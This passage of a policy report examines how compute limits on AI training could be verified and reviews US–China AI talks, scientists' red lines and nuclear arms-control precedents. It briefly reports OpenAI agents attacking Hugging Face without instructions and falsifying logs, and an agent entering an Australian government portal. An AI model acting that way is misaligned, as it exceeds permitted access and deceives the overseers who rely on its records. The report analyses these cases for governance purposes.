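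Satellite images can help identify the largest data centres. A site of about 10 MW or more usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment to remove the heat from its chips. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few ordinary buildings of that size have cooling towers. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from this single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a government trying to hide even a 100,000-chip site might succeed.

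Electricity records can help inspectors confirm suspicions about a site, but seldom help them find a suspicious one. Data centres use power steadily day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors looking for smaller data centres also have to rule out more innocent ones, since the world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and at least 10,000 above 0.1 MW. The records belong to utilities that the suspected government may control, and they don't include sites that generate their own power.

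### Inspections and the arithmetic of sampling

In Shavit's design, an inspector compares a chip's serial number with the declaration, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the chip's log of its past work and looks for signs of tampering. A government that doesn't want foreigners in its data centres could remove the storage drives and send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

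Nobody has to examine every chip. Suppose a government misuses 1 per cent of its chips. Each random check has a 0.99 chance of landing on an innocent chip, so 300 checks find at least one misused chip with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The result is almost the same whether the government owns 100,000 chips or 10 million. It depends on four assumptions:

- The list of chips is complete.
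- The government can't influence which chips the inspectors choose.
- Evidence of misuse is still on the chip when the inspectors arrive.
- Inspectors always recognise that evidence.

If inspectors recognised misuse only half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78 per cent chance of detecting it, and inspectors would need about 600 checks to restore the chance to 95 per cent. If the government misused one chip in a thousand, 300 checks would detect it only about a quarter of the time. If all the assumptions hold, a clean result would raise a government's estimate of the probability that its rival is complying from 60 per cent to about 97 per cent, well above the two-thirds it needs in the assurance game.

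Shavit calculated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year, because a developer who spread the run over a year would need only about one chip in 95,000. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. If the chips were H100s and the run used 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, six inspectors could make the roughly 6,000 checks needed each year. Epoch counts 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of checks in both cases.

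Export controls could provide practice in checking compliance before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres, and remote walkthroughs in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera, as relatively established. It rates audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply to customers as new. Foreign buyers might accept such checks to get American chips, but that incentive doesn't apply to Chinese-made chips or to American companies at home.

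### Devices on chips and network links

The same chips can train a forbidden model or a harmless one, so an inspector needs a record of what the chips computed. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software copy part of the model from the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and store a short fingerprint of the copy. Nobody could reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. The developer would later have to produce a training history that leads to the same fingerprint, which is very hard to do with a false history.

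Some of the necessary features are already on the market. Several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. But such features may not withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

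Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable to speculative and found that those a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could probably falsify the count.

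Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both governments can inspect them, and engineers can add them to existing chips. They can record a sample of the data passing between chips, or measure power use. Harack, Trager and colleagues think that engineers could design and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025, a report from a research group at Oxford). That seems plausible for simple sensors, but Baker and colleagues warn that recording all traffic between chips would require companies to redesign some of their most advanced networking equipment, and that precise measurements might require a device for every chip, so millions in total.

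One sensor per rack of computers would be cheaper but less exact. If the sensors measured total computation only to within 5 per cent, a company with 580,000 chips could hide the 29,000-chip run within the margin of error. Ansari adds that software can recognise AI training from power and network patterns with 95 per cent accuracy when the owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

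*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only where a data centre connects to the outside world, which is much simpler than attaching a device to every chip. The recordings provide raw evidence of what a declared cluster did, but they do not help find undeclared ones.

### Re-running samples of declared work

A developer could falsify its records to make a forbidden run look like an ordinary one. To test the records, inspectors can start from a saved version of the model, repeat a short part of the training with the declared data and settings, and see whether they get the next saved version. Repeating 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ run would occupy about 290 chips for 100 days.

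Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same result, because small differences in how chips handle numbers add up. Inspectors therefore have to accept results that are close enough, and a skilled cheater might fabricate records that fall within the tolerance without having done the training. Researchers have devised extra tests to catch this, but none is a complete solution.

The developer will also refuse to hand over its code and data. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard and that neither can secretly read from. It would work as follows:

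1. During training, approved equipment produces a fingerprint of the model, data and code, and gives it to the inspectors.
2. Later, the developer sends the real files to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprint.
4. They re-run samples and apply any tests the treaty requires.
5. The inspectors receive only the result, such as "complies" or "does not comply".

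Such a centre would largely answer the objection that inspectors could learn how to build better models. None exists, and one would need the same protection against tampering as the sealed computer for pathogen tests. Harack and colleagues list a plan for building one among the most useful projects for researchers.

### Staff who know what happened

Large AI projects employ many people, any of whom might reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, not counting everyone who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 95 per cent.

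People are a less independent source of evidence than chips, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their families. An engineer who gives information to foreign inspectors also risks prosecution for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Inspectors would ask only about violations, which limits what they learn about anything else. Interviews can also reveal inconsistent stories, even when nobody intends to tell the truth.

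These methods need almost no new technology, so governments could start with them while engineers work on the rest. They also help protect the technical checks, because sabotaging a chip design or swapping hardware usually involves more people who could report it. But if AI systems take over much of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

### What weakens computing power as a measure

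All these checks assume that dangerous models require a lot of computing power, but more efficient algorithms reduce the amount needed. MIRI cites a fall of two-thirds a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 29,000-chip model in the same 100 days with about 9,700 chips after one year and about 3,200 after two. A 9,700-chip site is already just below the size that satellites reliably detect, and faster chips would shrink the site further.

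The rule of thumb also counts only the main training run. Developers use more computing power afterwards to train the model to solve problems and to let it reason for longer before it answers. A limit on the main run would miss both. Inspectors could count all large-scale work on declared chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, but they can't track a model once it leaves the data centre. Shavit notes that anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model may be able to run it on ordinary consumer chips.

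Satellites can't detect training that is split among many small sites, because none needs unusual cooling. Harack and colleagues assume developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency, but still think rules for data centres could be verifiable. Their plan would require inspectors to cover small data centres too. Undeclared chips are the more serious problem, because fingerprints, sensors and sampling work only on chips inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower.

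Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system can keep a given level of AI ability out of reach forever. Verification could instead monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap to develop. MIRI's treaty would need more than this. Governments could make checks effective for longer by restricting chip production or research into better algorithms, but restrictions on research are very hard to verify.

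### What nuclear inspections achieved, and how slowly

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count launchers under their 1972 agreement on nuclear missiles. They began regular inspections on each other's territory only under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, when inspectors watched the destruction of a whole class of missiles. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make that treaty possible. A later treaty allowed random inspections of long-range missiles.

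Civilian nuclear inspections took even longer to mature. Shavit compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries use nuclear material as they have declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared material. States did not agree on wider powers to look for undeclared activity until 1997. Koopmanschap and Barten see the same difficulty in detecting undeclared activity as the weak point of AI verification.

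Nuclear inspections have nevertheless been useful. Shavit credits them with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, though alliances and deterrence also contributed. Ansari argues that AI equipment, like the IAEA's, only needs to reveal tampering, not make it impossible. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one to see what AI inspectors could adopt.

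AI inspectors would have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. A chip can produce a fingerprint of its own work, which a missile can't, and a handful of factories supply the whole world with chips. But the computing power needed for a given ability falls each year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. Researchers also disagree about how long chip production will stay so concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to change in the coming years, while Ansari believes the opportunity is closing about as fast as engineers can develop the hardware. China's effort to build its own chip industry supports Ansari's view, because if it succeeds, a register of chips would depend on Beijing admitting inspectors to its factories.

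Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable. That would be very fast by nuclear standards, but funding has not matched that pace. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of verification hardware in 2024, and another $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware projects. The chips in the worked example would cost more than sixty times the high end of that combined funding.

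### Promises from easiest to hardest to check

It is easier to prove that something happened than that it didn't. A developer can show that it tested a particular model, but showing that nobody in its country trained a larger one requires accounting for every large group of chips. The ranking below is a judgement based on these studies. Harack and colleagues rated the first, fifth and last promises directly.

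| Promise | How the other side could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a joint project | Both governments see the money, staff and results | Now |
| Declare every data centre with 100,000 or more chips | Satellite images, company records and intelligence | Now, with some risk of concealment |
| Keep exported chips at agreed sites | Serial numbers, video walkthroughs and random visits | Now, on a small scale |
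| Run agreed tests on a named model | A sealed computer runs the tests and reports the result | After further pilots |
| Keep training in declared data centres below a limit | Sampling, network devices and re-running | After a few years of serious effort |
| Report every serious AI accident | Victims, whistleblowers and intelligence | Only in part |
| Train nothing above a limit anywhere | All methods together | Only while the limit requires a very large site |
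| Restrict how AI-enabled weapons behave | Access to secret military software | Probably only in part, even after five years of effort |

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons is among the hardest commitments to verify. Even an inspector who had seen the software couldn't rule out that the military replaced it the next day. A promise that both governments wanted to keep anyway could work without inspections. But each government would be tempted to break a limit on AI training, so that limit would need checks that don't yet exist.

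## What official and unofficial talks have produced

The United States and China have made several promises to each other about AI since 2023, none of which provides for inspections. Most are a sentence or two in summaries that each government wrote separately, so their value depends on what officials did afterwards.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The United States and China, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, signed the declaration of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to identify shared risks, but set no limits or deadlines. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

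The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, from which Xiao Qian later borrowed risk categories. But the United States and China did not both sign the joint statements at the next two summits. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed but the United States refused.

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side with a State Department colleague. Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. In August the governments discussed a second round, but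 none took place before Biden left office.

The two countries found it easier to agree at the United Nations. In March 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries with AI. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so supporting each other's committed them to little.

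Biden and Xi made a more specific statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House announced that they had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary included the same point. Nuclear decisions were apparently not on the agenda when their delegations met in Geneva six months earlier.

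The commitment covers only the final decision. AI could still analyse the radar and satellite data that a president relies on to judge whether an attack has begun, and a president who responded to a false warning would still formally be in control of the decision. Asia Financial noted that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. Biden had two months left in office, and the next official AI talks took place almost two years later.

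### How trade officials restarted the talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced that he and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and that Xi would come to Washington in the autumn. A centre at Fudan University thought the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious, describing the promise of the new channels for consultation as uncertain.

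Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue. Bessent had already said that talks were possible because America was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Both explanations make talks easier to defend at home, but they also make concessions harder because each public has heard that the other side needs the agreement more.

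The first session took place in the United States the weekend before Xi's visit in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Ministry of Commerce as calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, so the Geneva talks could still count as an earlier AI dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, standard diplomatic language that reveals little about their content. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans suggested an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

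Putting AI under the trade consultations has advantages. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese delegation, are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and they already meet regularly. But a quarrel over tariffs could now halt the AI talks too. Trade officials also need advice from people who understand AI models, and neither government has said publicly which technical agencies will provide it.

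### The American and Chinese texts

The Washington summit of 23–25 September produced the most detailed official agreement on AI so far, which is three sentences long. The table compares the White House version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

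| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
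| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

The two versions agree on everything officials have to do. The difference in names matters little as long as both sides mean AI in general, but it could cause confusion if they later negotiate about superintelligence in the researchers' sense, because an American official who proposed limits on "SI" might seem to mean ordinary chatbots. That is a good reason for any later text to define the systems it covers by what they can do.

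Neither version defines an incident, names an office or gives a time limit for sending an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what information an alert would contain. Xinhua's list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This promise is separate from the AI item, although a runaway military system would be relevant to both.

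The two leaders described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Those limits leave room for an exchange of alerts but not for a joint inspectorate.

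CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* called the summit more pomp than substance. Analysts cited in the CBS News report also saw no major breakthrough, but they valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways during the interview, which Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes at length:

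- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person being involved.

These rules would have different effects on a warship whose defences automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The first would require a person to take part in every shot, even when the crew has only seconds to react. The second would allow automatic fire unless the shots counted as a major action. The third would apply only to the order that started the operation, after which AI could choose targets on its own.

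In Xinhua's account, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted sentence is less specific than Bessent's account because it does not mention weapons or military decisions. It is also a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted. Xinhua's account is therefore compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm it.

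VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. In Lima, by contrast, each government published its own version of the same sentence. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military uses of AI, but it is a weaker commitment because China could later deny Bessent's version without contradicting anything it has published. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

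The word "involved" is also a problem because a person can be involved in every decision yet have time to check almost nothing. A commander who must approve 120 recommended targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can act faster than its enemies. Liao added that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless both sides define which decisions people must make. The United States is moving in the same direction. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

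Trump's remarks after the meeting also concerned civilian AI. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he had said at the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The guardrails are most likely to be rules that each country writes for itself, because such rules would be consistent with both statements.

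### Whether the dialogue and the channel work

There is no public evidence that the technical exchange due by November took place. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange testing methods in Shenzhen. EconoTimes noted on the eve of the summit that the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange, and that China's public summary did not mention testing. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe a conversation between the leaders but no session at which specialists compared tests. The leaders met the deadline only if that conversation counts as an exchange.

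Neither government has named a permanent head of the dialogue. Bessent speaks for it in Washington, and He Lifeng is the obvious counterpart because he leads the trade consultations. If they lead it, they will have to delegate most of the work, since neither is an AI specialist.

The two governments have agreed on the incident channel, but Veja reported that officials still had to settle the details when the leaders met in Shenzhen. By the end of November, neither government had announced that the channel was operating or had been tested. Preparations may be further along than is publicly known, because governments often keep the details of crisis communications confidential. But at least the domestic half of the system has to be public, because companies can't report to an office they don't know about.

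Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami would probably come from the two leaders' own meeting.

### What scientists from both countries have asked for

Scientists have been more specific than governments. The best-known unofficial series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Participants sign a joint statement at the end of each meeting.

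| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Register the most capable models, require outside audits, and spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Agree on red lines for AI systems, and have governments enforce them |
| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe, and fund independent research on verification |
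| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require safety assurances before release, set red lines that others can verify, and invest in systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement's five red lines are the clearest. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
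4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

Whether an action crosses one of the red lines depends on how words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are interpreted. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they acted without instructions and falsified logs, which comes close to crossing the fourth and fifth lines. But nobody had defined how much damage counts as serious, and no institution had the authority to decide whether the agents had crossed a line. Participants recognised this gap at the later meetings. In Venice they turned to emergency preparations and verification, and in Shanghai they asked for red lines that outsiders could check.

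The requests have also become less precise about money. The Ditchley statement specified a third of research budgets, which anyone could check against a company's accounts if the company published them. A request to "invest in" safe design is easier for scientists to sign and for companies to satisfy. The vaguer wording probably helped keep Chinese and Western scientists together, but made it harder for them to tell whether anyone had acted on their requests.

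The longest-running unofficial dialogue on military AI began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS. Its first leaders were John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The former officials, officers and technical experts who take part have written a joint glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions are useful because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes "AI safety" measures may seem to be talking about defence against enemies. The glossary also gives negotiators wording that people from both countries have already accepted, so they do not have to begin by arguing over it. They would still have to decide which systems a treaty should cover, because that is a political choice.

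Other meetings in 2025 and 2026 had narrower aims. In Singapore in April 2025, more than a hundred researchers, including Americans and Chinese, drew up a shared list of priorities for safety research that laboratories could use immediately. It covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. A year later, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren visited Shanghai and Beijing to try to start a dialogue on loss of control, and in July 2026 nuclear security experts met at the training centre near Beijing. These two meetings mainly built contacts, whose value will become clear only if the people involved later advise their governments.

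### How an idea reaches a government

Organisers of unofficial dialogues usually expect an idea to reach policy in stages. Experts first discuss it without committing their governments. If it survives discussion, they write it down in terms that officials in both countries could use. Well-connected participants then explain it to ministers or generals at home. Finally, an official who needs a solution adopts it, usually without saying where it came from. The idea can fail at any stage, and the last stage depends on events the experts do not control.

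The best-documented case concerns missile defence. The Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons began in 1957 and brought American and Soviet scientists together when their governments had few other contacts. In January 1964, at a meeting in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more, leaving both poorer and no safer. Soviet participants, who saw defence as plainly good, found the argument strange.

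Soviet leaders saw it the same way for several years. When American officials made the argument to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he rejected it angrily. But American scientists kept meeting senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller study group. Some of the Soviet scientists came to agree and advised their government. In June 1968 Moscow announced that it was willing to discuss limits on defensive as well as offensive missiles. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

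The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traced this path in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using Soviet sources and interviews, and concluded that the scientists had influenced Soviet policy. The timing supports that conclusion, because the argument appeared in the unofficial meetings years before Soviet leaders accepted it. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to accept a limit. The defences around Moscow worked badly, and once the United States announced its own system in 1967, a limit would also restrain American technology. The scientists probably explained to Moscow why limiting both sides made sense, while the American programme made the question urgent. It is hard to say whether the treaty would have come without the scientists.

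The idea took eight years to get from Udaipur to a signed treaty. If dialogues on AI work as slowly, a proposal from the 2023 meeting at Ditchley Park would become policy in 2031, long after the models it was written for are out of date.

The Lima statement is harder to credit to unofficial talks. American, British and French officials had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and the Biden administration wrote the policy into its Nuclear Posture Review that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise. The wording therefore came from governments. Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and similar meetings may have helped persuade Beijing that the request was not a trap, but no public record shows that they did.

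### Why it is easy to overcount successes

People are more likely to write about dialogues that seem to have worked. Participants like to describe their part in a treaty, historians find a treaty more interesting than a meeting that produced nothing, and organisers need successes to show to donors. Suppose that 10 of 100 dialogues influence a government, and that people write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Readers will then see a success rate of 47 per cent (8 of 17), when the real rate is 10 per cent.

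Failures are also hard to recognise, because an idea can go unused for years before an official needs it. Someone who had assessed Pugwash's work on missile defence after the Glassboro summit would have wrongly called it a failure. It is just as easy to credit talks with a success they did not cause. If experts propose a hotline and governments later create one, the experts may only have predicted what the governments were about to do.

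The charity adviser Founders Pledge considered unofficial diplomacy in its 2021 assessment of conflict between great powers, but left the question of how well such programmes work to further research. The evidence on whether they work for AI has not improved much since then. The scientists' statements and the official documents now use some of the same language about human control and red lines, but that language could have come from the same news coverage, so the overlap does not show that the talks influenced governments.

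A fairer test would start before the results are known. A researcher could list the proposals made at every US–China dialogue on AI held in 2025 and 2026, then check five years later how many of them appeared in official texts. Proposals from experts who never met anyone from the other country would provide a comparison. If governments adopted 12 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, that would suggest the meetings had little effect. This test would include the proposals that governments did not adopt, though the comparison would be imperfect because better-connected experts are more likely to be invited to dialogues.

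### Whether talks are cheap or dangerous

Sceptics say that promises are easy to make, and game theory partly supports them. In the assurance game, even a government that has decided to race gains if its rival holds back. It will promise restraint just as an honest government would, so the rival learns almost nothing from the promise. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

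The objection is strong against declarations such as Bletchley's and against the Shenzhen understanding, but weaker against practical arrangements. Neither government has much to gain by giving the other a false phone number for its incident office or misleading it about what a term means. Both are better off if notices reach the right people. Talks can therefore produce contacts and definitions even if the governments do not believe each other's promises, and these make up most of what the September agreement calls for.

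Sceptics also worry about intelligence gathering. Chinese participants often come from institutions with official links, such as Liu Chong's CICIR, and an American who talks to them should assume that the Ministry of State Security may read the notes. But those links are also why the meetings can influence Beijing. An entirely independent Chinese scholar might be safer to talk to, but people in power would be less likely to listen to them. It is therefore sensible to keep to the lower-risk topics described earlier.

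Talks could also become a substitute for action. A government under pressure to do something about AI can point to a dialogue while its companies continue as before. It is reasonable to suspect this of the United States, because Trump wants to leave AI exactly where it is. Beijing's failure to publish objectives, which Xiao criticised, raises the same doubt about China. But cancelling the talks would not make either government regulate its companies. Critics would do better to judge the talks by results that each government could fail to deliver.

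### Results that would count as success

The easiest result to check is whether the two offices reply to messages on the incident channel. They could send each other a test message once a month at an unannounced hour and publish how many received a reply within, say, 60 minutes. An office that answered only 80 per cent of messages on time would have about a 7 per cent chance of passing all twelve tests in a year (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), so passing them all would be good evidence that its equipment and staff were reliable.

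Drills cannot show whether anyone would answer during a political crisis, and Beijing has refused military calls in past crises. A better test of willingness to talk is whether scheduled meetings continue after a shock. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen went ahead three days after the new American chip rule, which is mildly encouraging, but both presidents had other reasons to attend. A technical session held on time during a dispute over Taiwan would be much stronger evidence.

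Real incidents would best show whether the talks have worked. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that its agent had entered a government portal. If an American or Chinese company's agent entered a system in the other country, success would mean that the company's government told the other government within a day of the company's discovery and before the news became public. One such notice would be worth more than another declaration, especially if it embarrassed the government that sent it.

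A reasonable target for the dialogue by the end of 2027 would be for both governments to publish the same definition of a reportable incident, word for word, and for testers from both countries to run the same test for dangerous abilities on the same open-weight model. For military AI, the first step would be for Beijing and Washington to publish the Shenzhen understanding, with a list of the decisions that a person must make.

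## What nuclear, pandemic and climate cooperation show

The United States and China have been trying to cooperate on nuclear weapons, disease and climate change for much longer than on AI. Researchers study all three because a nuclear war or a pandemic could itself be a global catastrophe, and extreme warming would make other crises worse. The record of these efforts also gives some evidence of which kinds of cooperation last when political relations break down.

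### How far apart the arsenals are

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The American military stockpile is about 3,700, the low end of the range The News International gives for the United States and Russia. Including retired warheads, the United States had 5,177 in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The gap is closing quickly. The American stockpile is now about six times China's, down from almost 12 times when Tong Zhao (2020), a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, compared them.

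The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which means adding roughly 100 a year. But Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said in February 2026 that China might reach parity with the United States within four or five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). To match the US stockpile of 3,700 warheads in five years, China would have to add about 600 a year, nearly as many as it has now. President Trump, quoted by Tang (2026) in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, estimated ten years, which would still require adding about 300 a year.

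China probably lacks the plutonium for either. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that it has about 2.9 tonnes for weapons, enough for perhaps 1,000 warheads. By some estimates, two new reactors could produce another 330 kilograms a year, enough for about 110 warheads at the same amount per warhead. China says the reactors are for civilian use only.

Parity in long-range missiles is more plausible. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, China could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). But China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, while the United States keeps many ready to launch.

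### Official nuclear talks since 2023

American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, for the first time in nearly five years. They produced no specific result and set no date for another round (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*). Nine days later, Biden and Xi told their officials to continue the talks. But on 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry said it would hold off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

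New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It never covered China, but the United States now cites China's buildup as a reason not to replace it with another two-country treaty. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno called such a treaty "simply inappropriate" because the United States now faces several nuclear powers, according to Japan Today's *U.S. accuses China of secret nuclear testing* (2026). If Washington insists on including China and China refuses to negotiate, the American and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, will also remain without limits.

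DiNanno also accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 seismic event at the Lop Nur test site, which Yeaw called a "probable explosion". China denies the test and says Washington wants a pretext to resume its own testing. Yeaw says China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Stations that close would make it easier to check accusations about future tests.

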